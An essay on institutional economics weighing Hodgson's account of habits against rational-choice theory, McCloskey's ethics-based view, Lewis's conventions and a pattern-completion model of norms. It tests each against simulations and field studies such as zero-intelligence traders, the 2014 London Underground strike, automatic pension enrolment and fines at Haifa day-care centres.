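In *The Hidden Persuaders*, Hodgson (2003) defines a habit as a propensity to behave in a particular way in a particular class of situations. This propensity is distinct from the behaviour and can persist without it. A retired typist who has not touched a keyboard for ten years will still find the keys without looking. Hodgson therefore rejects Becker's description of habit as a positive relation between past and current consumption. The distinction also keeps the account from being circular, because an observer can test for the propensity by presenting the cue.

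Driving on the left or the right is a simple case of what Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, calls a convention, a particular and arbitrary version of a rule that every country needs.

Claire learns to drive in Lyon. At first she has to think about keeping right. Her instructor corrects her, and oncoming cars give her a strong reason to comply. After some months she keeps right without thinking, so the institution has given her a habit.

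The habit then affects what she notices and wants. Before she crosses a street, she looks left because the nearest cars come from there. She feels uneasy in a car that keeps left. If she hires a car in London, she may still reach for the gear lever with her right hand and hit the door, even though she knows the law and has every reason to obey it.

Back in Lyon, her habit helps to sustain the convention, though no one involved is trying to preserve it. Every driver who meets her has one more reason to keep right. She sounds her horn at anyone who strays, and her daughter watches from the back seat.

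Economists such as Andrew Schotter and Robert Sugden explain part of this without referring to habits. Once most drivers keep right, keeping right is the rational choice for everyone else. Hodgson accepts this but thinks it leaves out how drivers come to understand what they see. Claire could not learn from other drivers until someone had taught her to recognise a lane, a signal and an oncoming car.

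### How a rule can change what people want

A driver who sees a police car slows down to avoid a fine. She wanted to avoid fines before she saw it, so the police have changed her plan but not her preferences. Hodgson contrasts her with a commuter who takes the bus to save money and reduce pollution. When the bus company withdraws the service, he has to drive. At first he still prefers public transport, but after driving every day he may come to prefer the car and might keep driving even if the buses returned.

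Hodgson calls this process reconstitutive downward causation. It is "downward" because it runs from a social system to the individuals in it, and "reconstitutive" because it changes those individuals as well as limiting their options. He follows the psychobiologist Roger Sperry's principle that a higher-level cause works only through ordinary causes at the lower level, so he is not claiming that mysterious social forces control people. The loss of the bus changes what the commuter does each morning, repeating the new routine forms a habit, and the habit changes his preferences. Hodgson says he can identify no mechanism by which institutions reshape people's purposes without working through habits.

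In *Downward Causation*, Hodgson later writes that "causation" is misleading here and that he will speak of "reconstitutive downward effects" instead. He still holds that people get used to the pattern an institution imposes and may come to prefer it.

But repetition does not always make people like something. After a year in traffic, the commuter might wish he took the bus. Hodgson cites the fable of the sour grapes and the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people adjust their view of the alternatives to make a difficult choice more acceptable. These explain why someone might come to like driving, but not when he would come to hate it. Hodgson can therefore explain why a commuter's tastes have changed better than he can predict whose tastes will change.

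### Why deliberation needs habits

Hodgson also argues that people could not deliberate without habits. To work out the best lunch in the café, Nadia has to recognise a sandwich, read a price and subtract. She learnt these skills through practice and now uses them automatically. Saying that she adopted the rules of arithmetic because they maximise her utility does not explain where her first rules came from, since she would have needed some rules of calculation to find that out. Learning raises a similar problem, because while Nadia is still learning how to compare options, she cannot be using the best method of comparing them.

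Hodgson, in *Imagine Economics as an Evolutionary Science*, adds that instinct came before habit and habit before reason, both in human evolution and in each child's development. He takes up the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people choose deliberately when their habits clash. For example, Claire never thinks about which side of the road to drive on in Lyon, but she thinks about it constantly in London.

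Maximisation cannot explain every rule that people follow, because maximising itself requires rules. But someone who already has those rules may still be maximising when she uses them, just as a calculator adds correctly with circuits it did not choose. Hodgson concludes that habit has explanatory priority over rational choice, and that neoclassical economics is a special case of institutional economics. This goes too far, because habits can come before rational choice and still explain little about a particular choice. For example, two people who have learnt the same language and arithmetic may buy different lunches.

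### Rules as constraints

The new institutional economists, by contrast, take preferences as given. North calls institutions "humanly devised constraints". Williamson explains firms by the cost of making deals, so a company employs a welder, instead of hiring one for each job, when employment makes their dealings cheaper. Hodgson would add that a welder who joins a firm also acquires new skills and loyalties.

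McCloskey (2015), in *Max U versus Humanomics*, complains that this approach reduces institutions to budget lines, so that a law against theft becomes one more price, like the price of coffee. She accepts that prices matter, but she thinks that behaviour also depends on law and on a group of influences that she labels S, for speech, stories, shame and the sacred. If shame and prices tend to change together, an economist who measures only prices will attribute to them some of the effect of shame. She gives the example of jaywalking, which is illegal in both Germany and Evanston, Illinois, and attributes the difference in behaviour between the two places to people's ethics.

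McCloskey accuses North of misreading the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who studied the tolls that caravans in Morocco paid for safe passage around 1900. North saw the tolls as informal constraints that made trade possible where no state could protect it. Geertz and his co-authors had written that the toll was "rather more than a mere payment" and belonged to a system of moral rituals. McCloskey is right about the text, but both descriptions could be true, since a ritual can be sacred to the people who perform it and also keep caravans safe. We would need to know what people did when they could rob a caravan and get away with it to tell whether the ritual's sacredness affected their behaviour.

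McCloskey takes another case from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Economists tried to reduce absenteeism among nurses in India by introducing time clocks, but the nurses conspired with their bosses and kept missing work. Acemoglu and Robinson blame the institutions surrounding the hospitals, while McCloskey blames the lack of a professional ethic, which she says nurses from the Philippines do have.

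The case does not decide between the economist's explanation and McCloskey's. A time clock gives a nurse an incentive only if someone acts on what it records, and the bosses were on the nurses' side. An economist can therefore say that the new constraint never took effect, while McCloskey can ask why the bosses felt no shame. A hospital that docked pay automatically would provide a better test, especially if someone also recorded how the nurses treated patients when they did show up.

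McCloskey also argues from the scale of economic growth. Real income per person in countries such as Britain and Japan has risen at least twentyfold since 1800. If bad rules had once wasted 80 per cent of what an economy could produce with its existing methods, perfect rules would have raised its income only fivefold, from 20 to 100. New methods must account for the rest, and she attributes them to a change in ethics that gave ordinary people liberty and dignity. Her arithmetic counts against any theory in which better rules merely put existing resources to better use. It does not exclude the possibility that rules encouraged invention, which she acknowledges good rules might do.

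McCloskey says that in eighteenth-century Britain ethics changed but institutions did not. Hodgson counts even table manners as an institution, so he would call a change in what people honour an institutional change. They agree more than their different uses of the word "institution" suggest, though McCloskey puts more weight on how quickly norms can change. She points out that British attitudes to married women in paid work changed swiftly from the 1960s.

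### An actor who completes patterns

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) offer a more formal theory in which society also comes first. They model a person as an actor with something like a large language model in her head, a network that has learnt from human writing to predict how a text continues. She decides what to do by predicting what someone like her would do.

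Their equations describe a decision in four steps:

1. Alice observes something, and a description of it enters her workspace, a temporary store of text.
2. She adds more text, one piece at a time. For some pieces, she puts a question to the network, which gives each possible answer a probability that depends on everything in the workspace so far, and she draws one answer. For others, she searches her memory for the item most similar to a query.
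3. She puts a last question to the network, such as "What does Alice do next?", and does what the answer describes.
4. She stores the whole episode in memory, where it can affect later decisions.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory of a rule against eating apples would have a stronger effect, and it would come to mind in many other situations. If there were a plate on the table instead of a banana, she would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned this. If she first asked herself when her next meal was, and the answer was a feast in an hour, she might eat nothing.

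Nobody has given Alice a utility function. Her liking for apples is a line of text that makes some continuations more probable than others.

Leibo and colleagues describe two decision procedures, each made up of questions that Alice asks herself. In the rational one, she asks what her options are, what would follow from each and which has the highest expected value. The other is the logic of appropriateness, which they take from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. Here she asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people literally talk to themselves in this way.

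On this theory, conventions influence behaviour through memory. If someone could edit Claire's memories so that drivers kept left in more and more of them, she would become steadily more likely to keep left. Sanctions also work through memory. If Claire sees one driver sound his horn at another for straying from the left, she becomes less likely to stray, although nobody has punished her. Leibo and colleagues count behaviour as normative when strangers across a society share a convention of approving of it, or of disapproving of the alternative.

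They distinguish norms that a person can state and recall from norms that repetition has built into the network, which Hodgson would call habits. When the two conflict, they say, the built-in norm usually prevails. This would explain why Claire reaches for the gear lever with the wrong hand in London even though she knows where it is.

### Expected value as a learned norm

Leibo and colleagues conclude that calculating expected value is itself a social norm. Economists learn the procedure, and journals reject papers that violate its axioms. A manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble for it.

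They contrast these professionals with the bow makers of the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Harris and colleagues found in 2021 that expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in designing a bow. Most interviewees justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can make excellent tools without calculating which design is best.

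It is weaker evidence that rationality is only a norm. The worms whose choices satisfied GARP had no culture to learn from, so something other than a social norm must have made those choices consistent. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they mean an explicit procedure, which worms do not have. But then their theory explains why economists write down expected values, but not why a worm's choices fit a utility function.

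### Whether the theory is simpler

Leibo and colleagues say that their theory explains everything utility maximisation explains, and more, with fewer assumptions. A rational-choice theorist has to assume a maximising mechanism and then specify a utility function for each setting. Leibo and colleagues assume only pattern completion, so they think Occam's razor favours their theory.

This count omits most of what Leibo and colleagues assume. The network has learnt from an enormous amount of writing by people who were choosing, bargaining and explaining themselves, so it already contains much of the behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain. A modeller also has to decide what Alice remembers, which questions she asks and how to word them, whereas Nadia's utility function in the café was one line long. Leibo and colleagues object that economists bring in tastes from outside the model,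 but their own account brings in Bob's request from outside too.

They have also not shown that the two theories explain the same data. They argue that pattern completion can reproduce rational choice because an actor can learn the rational procedure. But if an actor can learn any procedure, the theory can fit any behaviour, which is the fault Hodgson finds in utility maximisation. A fair comparison would require fixing the network, the memories and the questions in advance, then checking whether Alice predicts the Allais choices or the price of a mug as well as prospect theory does with its few parameters. Hodgson observed in 1998 that parsimony can support habit as a basic assumption just as well as rationality, and it does not settle this dispute either.

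The theory has a better claim to explain where preferences come from. Leibo and colleagues say that a revealed-preference theorist, who assumes a fixed utility function, cannot account for someone whose preference changes from rock music to electronic music. Many economists would disagree, and they also have their own explanation of conventions.

### Norms as equilibria of games

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that people can sustain a convention because each does best to follow it as long as the others do. Suppose two drivers who meet pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise collide, at a cost of £10,000 each. If 90 per cent of the drivers Claire meets keep right, she loses £1,000 per meeting on average by keeping right and £9,000 by keeping left. She should keep right whenever more than half of the others do.

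Everyone keeping right and everyone keeping left are therefore both equilibria, meaning that nobody would gain by switching sides alone. This explains why the choice of side is arbitrary but stable. Lewis thought that people often settle on one equilibrium because of precedent, since each expects the others to do what they did before.

Game theorists explain other norms by adding sanctions. Suppose, for example, that two fishermen share a lake, and that each gains £30 by overfishing but costs the other £50. Each is tempted to overfish, but if both do, both are £20 worse off. If the village shuns anyone who overfishes, and being shunned is worse than losing £30, each does better not to overfish. The villagers must then have a reason to shun overfishers, perhaps because others would shun them if they did not. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment of this kind can stabilise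 almost any behaviour, so the theory explains why a norm persists better than it explains why the norm requires one behaviour rather than another.

Leibo and colleagues object that the modeller has to invent the payoffs, and that small changes to them may alter the result. This is a problem for the fishing example, where a milder form of shunning would achieve nothing, but it hardly matters for driving, because any payoffs that make a collision worse than passing safely give the same two equilibria.

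Hodgson, following the economist Alexander Field, objects that every game already has rules. The drivers need roads, cars and a way to tell which side is which. If another game explains those rules, that game has rules of its own. So game theory cannot explain how institutions arose among people who had none, but it can explain one convention by taking the others for granted. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala combine the two views by describing institutions as rules in equilibrium. Hodgson (2015) replies in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them.

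Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Its drivers had years of habit on the left, but the government had announced the date, so each driver could expect the others to switch. Lewis's theory explains this easily. The habit theory can explain why the drivers had to concentrate, but if habits alone had held the old convention in place, nobody could have changed it in a morning.

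### Stable tastes and stocks of experience

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes do not change capriciously or differ importantly between people. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of Bach becomes better at appreciating him, so each further hour gives her more of the musical enjoyment she always wanted, even though her underlying preferences have not changed. They treated advertising in a similar way, as a source of information.

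Hodgson finds it miraculous that such a person already has preferences for things that nobody has yet invented. Becker can reply that her stable tastes are only for basic things such as health, and that she discovers later what a new product does for them. But Hodgson also asks where the underlying utility function came from. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker added "social capital" to his model so that culture could affect choices, but Hodgson complains that Becker still took the function as given.

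Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy put habit inside the utility function in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, a person's utility depends on what she consumes now and on a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and fades with time. A smoker's past smoking makes her worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. She knows this and takes it into account when deciding how much to smoke.

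A two-year version of Hodgson's commuter example shows how the model works. A year of taking the bus always gives the commuter a utility of 5. A year of driving gives him 2 if he is out of practice and 6 if he drove the year before. He has not driven before, and he cares equally about both years.

| Year 1 | Year 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | Bus | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Bus | Car | 5 + 2 = 7 |
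| Car | Bus | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Car | Car | 2 + 6 = 8 |

If the buses run in both years, he takes the bus throughout. If they stop for the first year only, he has to drive that year. When they return, he compares 6 with 5 and keeps driving. His utility function is the same as before, though an observer would say his tastes had changed.

Now suppose the company announces in advance that the buses will run in the first year and stop in the second. He can take the bus until it stops, for a total of 7, or start driving at once, for a total of 8. So he gives up the bus a year early to get practice driving.

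### What would separate the accounts

We often cannot tell from ordinary sales figures whether people are maximising utility or following a habit. If Nadia had no ranking of lunches, only a habit of setting aside £12 for coffee and £12 for sandwiches, she would buy exactly what her utility function predicts, before and after the price of coffee rises. According to Hodgson, Becker himself showed in 1962 that habitual behaviour can produce the usual downward-sloping demand curve.

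The announcement about the buses is a better test. A commuter who forms habits without foreseeing them has no reason to give up the bus early, so one who does is probably looking ahead, as Becker and Murphy suppose. If he waits, the result is less clear, because a maximiser would also wait if he weighted next year's utility at less than three-quarters of this year's. In 1994, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported signs of foresight in American cigarette sales, but Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst later found that similar methods make milk look more addictive than cigarettes.

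Suppose Claire drives in London for ten years and then returns to Lyon. In a model with a single stock of past practice for each skill, her habit of keeping right has faded from disuse, wherever she is. On Hodgson's account, the sight of a French road may bring the habit back. An economist could give her a separate stock for each country, but that would mean accepting Hodgson's point that habits depend on cues.

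The accounts also differ on why other people's behaviour matters. In Lewis's game, it matters to Claire because it changes her chance of a collision. Leibo and colleagues expect precedent to influence people even when it changes no payoff. An experimenter could test this by showing participants what others had chosen in a task. The others would have no useful knowledge, nobody would see what the participants chose, and copying would earn no reward. If participants copied anyway, their payoffs would not explain it. Economists could still explain it by a taste for conformity, provided they had included one in the utility function before seeing the results.

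## Simulations and field studies of habits and institutions

Habit or chance can produce the same café sales as maximising utility. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Becker showed that a café would sell less coffee at a higher price even if its customers all chose at random.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Suppose 1,000 customers each bring £24 to Nadia's café, where coffee costs £2 and sandwiches cost £4. Each divides her money at random, with every split equally likely, and the café sells fractions of a cup. Some customers spend almost everything on coffee and others almost nothing, but the average is close to £12, which means they buy about six coffees and three sandwiches each on average. When coffee goes up to £3, they still spend an average of about £12 on it, which now buys four cups. These averages match the purchases Nadia made by maximising her utility.

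Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the splits need not be equally likely. If customers have income I and spend an average share a of it on coffee at price p, they buy aI/p cups on average, and this number falls as p rises. A maximiser with a utility function of the same family as Nadia's would buy the same amount. Half the customers could spend everything on coffee and the other half everything on sandwiches, and the café's sales would be the same as if all splits were equally likely.

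Sales fall partly because the higher price of coffee leaves everyone poorer. Becker removed this effect by giving the customers enough extra money to afford their old average purchases. Here each would need £6 more, making £30. They would then spend £15 on coffee, which buys five cups, still fewer than six.

Becker also considered the other extreme, the "inert" consumers described in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013). They buy whatever they bought last time if they can. Someone who always had ten coffees and one sandwich would need £34 after the price rise. Her £24 buys at most eight coffees, so she has to drink less coffee.

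Becker himself wrote, in a passage that the blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational", since the same evidence supports both. He thought this helped his side, because economists could keep their predictions about markets even if they were wrong about individuals. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues instead that if budget constraints alone explain those predictions, economists have a theory of institutions and no longer need to assume that people maximise utility. On this view, they also lose their grounds for inferring people's welfare from market prices, because a customer who ended up with 12 coffees by chance may not have wanted them.

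The argument does not show that people choose at random. Random shoppers would spend the same average share of their money on food at every income, whereas richer households spend a smaller share. The laboratory tests also showed that individuals are much more consistent than random choosers. But Peck's average purchases satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, so a researcher with only the café's totals could not detect the randomness. According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, six experiments have used Becker's random chooser as the alternative hypothesis to rational choice.

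Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker had not explained where prices come from. Shoppers who choose at random respond when coffee goes up to £3, but their behaviour does not explain why it costs £3.

### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled this gap almost by accident. As Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality*, students on his program trading course in 1989 took part in a double auction, a market in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask for a price at any time. Each of the six sellers knew only her own costs, and each of the six buyers knew only what the goods were worth to him. Prices soon settled in the low eighties, in line with the $82 to $86 predicted by supply and demand.

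The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked their teachers to enter one. Gode and Sunder's program had one line. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the value of the goods to it. It had no memory and did not learn. In a market of 12 copies, prices varied more than the students' had but still came close to the predicted level. The copies captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

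An example from Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, shows that every trader can avoid a loss without the market achieving the largest total gain. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7 and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5.

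The rest comes from the auction's rule that the highest bid goes first. Suppose two buyers, who value the good at 10 and 4, compete for a single unit. Each bids at random but never above his own value, so the second buyer wins only one time in five. The market loses 6 when he does, which makes the expected loss 1.2. A rival who valued the good at 9 would win 45 per cent of the time, but the market would lose only 1 each time, for an expected loss of 0.45. The expected loss from any single rival is never more than 1.25. The rule thus has much the same effect as weighing the chance of winning against the size of the gain, although the traders do not do this themselves.

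Sunder calculates how much each rule contributes to efficiency in a simple market with one efficient trade and any number of low-value buyers. If chance alone allocated the goods, efficiency could fall almost to zero. If traders have to honour their bids and the highest bid goes first, expected efficiency is at least 75 per cent, or at least 81 per cent if sellers can make offers too. But if the auction ends after a single round, the figure is only 50 per cent, because traders need time to find one another.

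### How little the traders need to know

Gode and Sunder called their traders "zero-intelligence" and described the ban on losses as market discipline. Without the ban, random traders produced erratic prices and low efficiency. Whether to credit the market or the traders for the ban's benefits therefore depends largely on who enforces it.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that a market could enforce a ban on trading at a loss. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but he cannot stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what that is. The ban therefore describes the trader's own refusal of any trade that would leave her worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat seem right, and Sunder's later account assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". Tubaro places the traders between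 maximisers and mindless machines, because every trade they make improves their position but they never look for the best one.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say a wheat market had settled if one buyer paid $624 for a contract, the next $371 and a later one $736. The standard deviation was 1.74 in a model whose traders use past offers to estimate which prices others will accept, then choose the offer with the highest expected gain. Something like maximisation therefore describes human prices much better than random bidding does, even though both produce efficient trades.

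*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price among random traders differs from the predicted price. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more goods for sale than buyers want. Competition should push the price down to $50. Random sellers never accept less than $50 but often get more, so the average price is too high. With symmetric supply and demand, errors in one direction offset errors in the other. Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a simple form of learning, and their prices came much closer to those of human traders.

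However, more sophisticated trading strategies do not always help the market. Some programs, called Kaplan traders after the economist who designed the first one, wait until two others have almost agreed and then take the deal. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes simulations in which they outperformed other types in an even mix but became inefficient once they were the majority. When there are too many Kaplan traders, few others are left to make the offers they are waiting for.

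Market efficiency also doesn't measure how the gains are divided among traders. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, recount how two trading programs consistently beat human traders in experiments at IBM in 2001. A trader in a double auction therefore has good reason to think hard about her bids, even if the market as a whole would work nearly as well without her effort.

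Economists still draw a strong conclusion from Gode and Sunder. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that market structure, "not trader sophistication, does most of the work". That is fair for the efficiency of a double auction but not for its prices. Market efficiency is therefore poor evidence that traders are maximising, and it is no evidence for habits either, because the random traders had none. They followed rules that limited what they could do, as institutions do in North's account, but the rules did not have to shape what they wanted.

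### Drivers on a ring road

In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (2004), Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen modelled habit as a possible influence on which side of the road drivers choose. They simulated cars on a two-lane ring road, half going clockwise and half anticlockwise, with no initial convention about which side to use. Each driver could see only a short way ahead. She chose a side by weighing the positions of the cars going her way, the positions of the oncoming cars and whether she was about to hit one. Hodgson and Knudsen could also add a habit, which grew stronger the more she had used one side. New drivers replaced those who collided.

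Drivers often settled on one side without any habit, but over a wide range of settings they did so more reliably with it. One reason is that a short view of the road can mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers keep right, and Claire can see three oncoming cars. The chance that most of the three are keeping left is 35 per cent. If they are and she copies them, she weakens a convention that was starting to form. If she could take account of nine cars, the chance of a misleading majority would fall to 27 per cent. Her habit partly makes up for her short view, because she formed it in response to cars she can no longer see.

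This also suggests how an economist would explain the result. A driver who wanted to avoid collisions and remembered past traffic would give it weight too, and she might do as well as a driver with a habit. The simulation does not rule this out, because Hodgson and Knudsen compared drivers with habits to drivers without them, not to drivers who made the best use of memory. A simulation also cannot show how any real country came to drive on one side of the road. This one does show that habit can help to create a convention, whereas Lewis's theory explains conventions by the drivers' expectations alone.

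### Commuters after a strike

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017), Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied what commuters did afterwards. Passengers' travel cards recorded where and when they entered and left the network, so the researchers could follow the same people for several weeks. They compared commuters whose usual journey the strike had disrupted with commuters it had hardly affected.

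About one in 20 of the disrupted commuters did not go back to their old route. Their new route had been available before the strike, and the strike had not made it any faster. So these people had probably been taking a worse route to work than they needed to, perhaps for years.

Commuters seemed to experiment too little, even allowing for the time it takes to try new routes, which is the obvious defence of the maximising model. Suppose an experiment takes a commuter 15 minutes and has one chance in 20 of revealing a route that saves two minutes each way. Over 220 working days that route would save her 880 minutes, so the experiment would save her 44 minutes on average, and she should try it. Larcom and his colleagues made a more careful estimate from the journey times and concluded that search costs were unlikely to explain the behaviour they had seen.

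They also found a larger effect where the Underground map distorts distances most. Two stations that look far apart on the map can be a short walk from each other, so a commuter who trusted it would have seen no point in trying the other station. The data therefore count against the view that commuters are maximisers who know roughly what they might gain from a new route, but not against the view that they maximise on confident but mistaken beliefs.

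The results don't fit a simple theory of habit very well either. Two days are too short to form a strong new habit, so the commuters who switched were probably responding to what they had learnt. Habit better explains why they had not looked for another route before. Some of the other 19 in 20 may have gone back to their old route out of habit and others because it was better, but the travel card data do not show which.

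### Shoppers who moved state

A habit that lasts for decades is harder to explain by poor information. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow looked for such a habit in the purchase records of about 38,000 American households, which covered 238 categories of packaged goods. They also knew where people had lived before. Because a brand that leads the market in one state may be far behind in another, they could compare people who had moved between states with lifelong residents of both.

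When people moved to another state, about 60 per cent of the gap in brand purchases between their old and new states disappeared immediately. The rest closed very slowly, taking about 20 years to halve. Present conditions alone can't explain this remaining gap, because migrants shop in the same places as their new neighbours, at the same prices and under the same advertising. Suppose a mayonnaise has 30 per cent of the sales of the two leading brands in someone's home state and 70 per cent in her new one. It would make up about 54 per cent of her purchases of those brands soon after she arrives, and about 62 per cent 20 years later.

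Past experience is a simpler explanation of the results than differences between migrants and people who stay. People choose where to live, so migrants might have different tastes to begin with. But this would explain the results only if migrants already shared some of the tastes of their destination state before they moved, and gradually lost the rest of their old tastes after they arrived.

The migrants could still be maximising utility if years of eating one brand have made them enjoy it more, as Stigler and Becker said of listening to Bach. Bronnenberg and his colleagues used a model of this kind. The data exclude the simplest version of the standard model, in which tastes are unrelated to past purchases. They also make it unlikely that migrants are merely uncertain about the new brand, since a jar of mayonnaise is cheap to try and it doesn't take 20 years to find out whether one likes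 it.

The study cannot distinguish an accumulated taste from a habit that does not reflect a preference ranking. One test, similar to the case of the commuter who gave up his bus early, would be to observe people who know a year in advance that they are moving. If both brands are sold at home, only a far-sighted consumer has a reason to start getting used to the one that will be cheaper or easier to find after the move.

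### Joining a pension by doing nothing

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a much smaller change than moving house. A large American company had required employees to sign up to join its pension plan. From April 1998 it enrolled new employees automatically, at 3 per cent of their pay, unless they opted out or chose another rate.

By the summer of 1999, 86 per cent of employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change, who had had longer to sign up. About three-quarters of the participants under the new rule were paying exactly 3 per cent, a rate that few people had chosen for themselves.

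The difference of 37 percentage points suggests that more than a third of employees would be in the plan under one rule and out of it under the other. Filling in a form and comparing funds takes effort, so a maximiser who was nearly indifferent would stay wherever the company put her. But the company added 50 cents to each dollar that longer-serving employees paid in, up to 6 per cent of their pay. Someone who earned $40,000 and stayed at 3 per cent was giving up $600 a year once she qualified. She might have had good reasons to want the cash now, but it is hard to believe that so many people were nearly indifferent.

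Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to model changes of mind, does better. Suppose the form takes an employee $50 worth of effort today, and each day's delay loses her $1.64 of the company's money. She multiplies everything after today by 0.7. Doing the form tomorrow therefore seems to cost her $35 in effort and $1.15 in lost money, much less than $50, so she puts it off. The next day she makes the same calculation. If she never notices the pattern, she may never fill in the form, although filling it in would leave her far better off.

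In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that set no default for its retirement savings plan and told new employees to say within a month whether they wanted to join. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. So many people who stay out of an opt-in plan have not decided against joining. This fits procrastination, but it also fits a fixed cost of dealing with the form, because once everyone has to return one, the cost no longer favours staying out.

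Employees might also take the default as advice from someone who knows more about pensions. A maximiser could reasonably do that, and it would explain why so many people stayed at exactly 3 per cent. The enrolment figures therefore rule out only a maximiser who knows what she wants and can easily change her pension. To test whether employees who keep the default are following advice, a company could tell them that it had picked the rate arbitrarily and see how many still kept it.

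### A fine for late parents

Defaults affect people who do nothing, but in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who had to decide every day whether to collect their children on time. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Some parents arrived late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for a parent who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

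In the centres with the fine, late arrivals roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres abolished the fine after the sixteenth week, but parents kept arriving late just as often. There was no such change in the four centres without a fine. Ten centres is a small sample, but the effect was large and went against the prediction that a higher price reduces demand.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents as well as what it cost, an explanation that institutional economists would welcome. On their account, parents used to think of the teacher's extra time as a favour, which it would be wrong to abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they still thought of it as a service after the fine was removed.

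They also offer an explanation in which parents maximise utility. The centres' contract did not say what would happen if parents were late. Suppose a mother thinks there is a one in ten chance that the owner will eventually ask her to take her child elsewhere, which she would pay 500 shekels to avoid. Being late therefore has an expected cost of 50 shekels. If another 20 minutes at work is worth 30 shekels to her, she comes on time. When the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels, she concludes that nothing worse will happen and stays at work. She still believes this after the fine ends, so she continues to come late.

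Both explanations predict the increase and its persistence, so the data are consistent with either. They are not consistent with parents who had fixed tastes and already knew how the owner would react. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by having the owners announce, without any fine, that they would never punish lateness. If parents had only been afraid of a penalty, they should then come late as often as they did after the fine, but if they had been reluctant to take advantage of the teacher, most should still arrive on time.

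### Where the maximising model fits best

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argue that the model explains behaviour best when people's surroundings leave them little choice. A firm in a competitive market has to seek profit or close, so an economist can predict what it will do without knowing anything about its owner's mind. Similarly, a political party that ignores votes loses office. The goal in such an explanation comes from the agent's position, and anyone in that position would have to behave as if they had that goal. A shopper faces no such pressure, because she can keep shopping after buying the wrong lunch. Satz and Ferejohn think this is why economists have had more success with firms than with consumers.

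Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, connected their argument with Gode and Sunder's traders in *Being There* (1997). He calls the rules, tools and routines around a person "scaffolding". In a double auction, the scaffolding constrains traders so tightly that even random bidders produce a result close to the theory's prediction. Where the scaffolding is weaker, the outcome depends more on how individuals think, and Clark expects the maximising model to do worse. On this account, the model's successes in markets give economists no reason to apply it, as Becker did, to marriage or friendship.

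Their argument needs a qualification, because some institutions shape behaviour strongly without pushing anyone towards the best choice. The American company's pension rule determined whether more than a third of its employees joined, but it worked by letting them do nothing, and most stayed at a rate that cost many of them part of the company's contribution. London's commuters had a fixed network, published fares and years of practice, but they faced no competitive pressure to stop taking slow trains. The maximising model fits where institutions remove or penalise people who depart from it, which is a narrower condition than having strong institutions.

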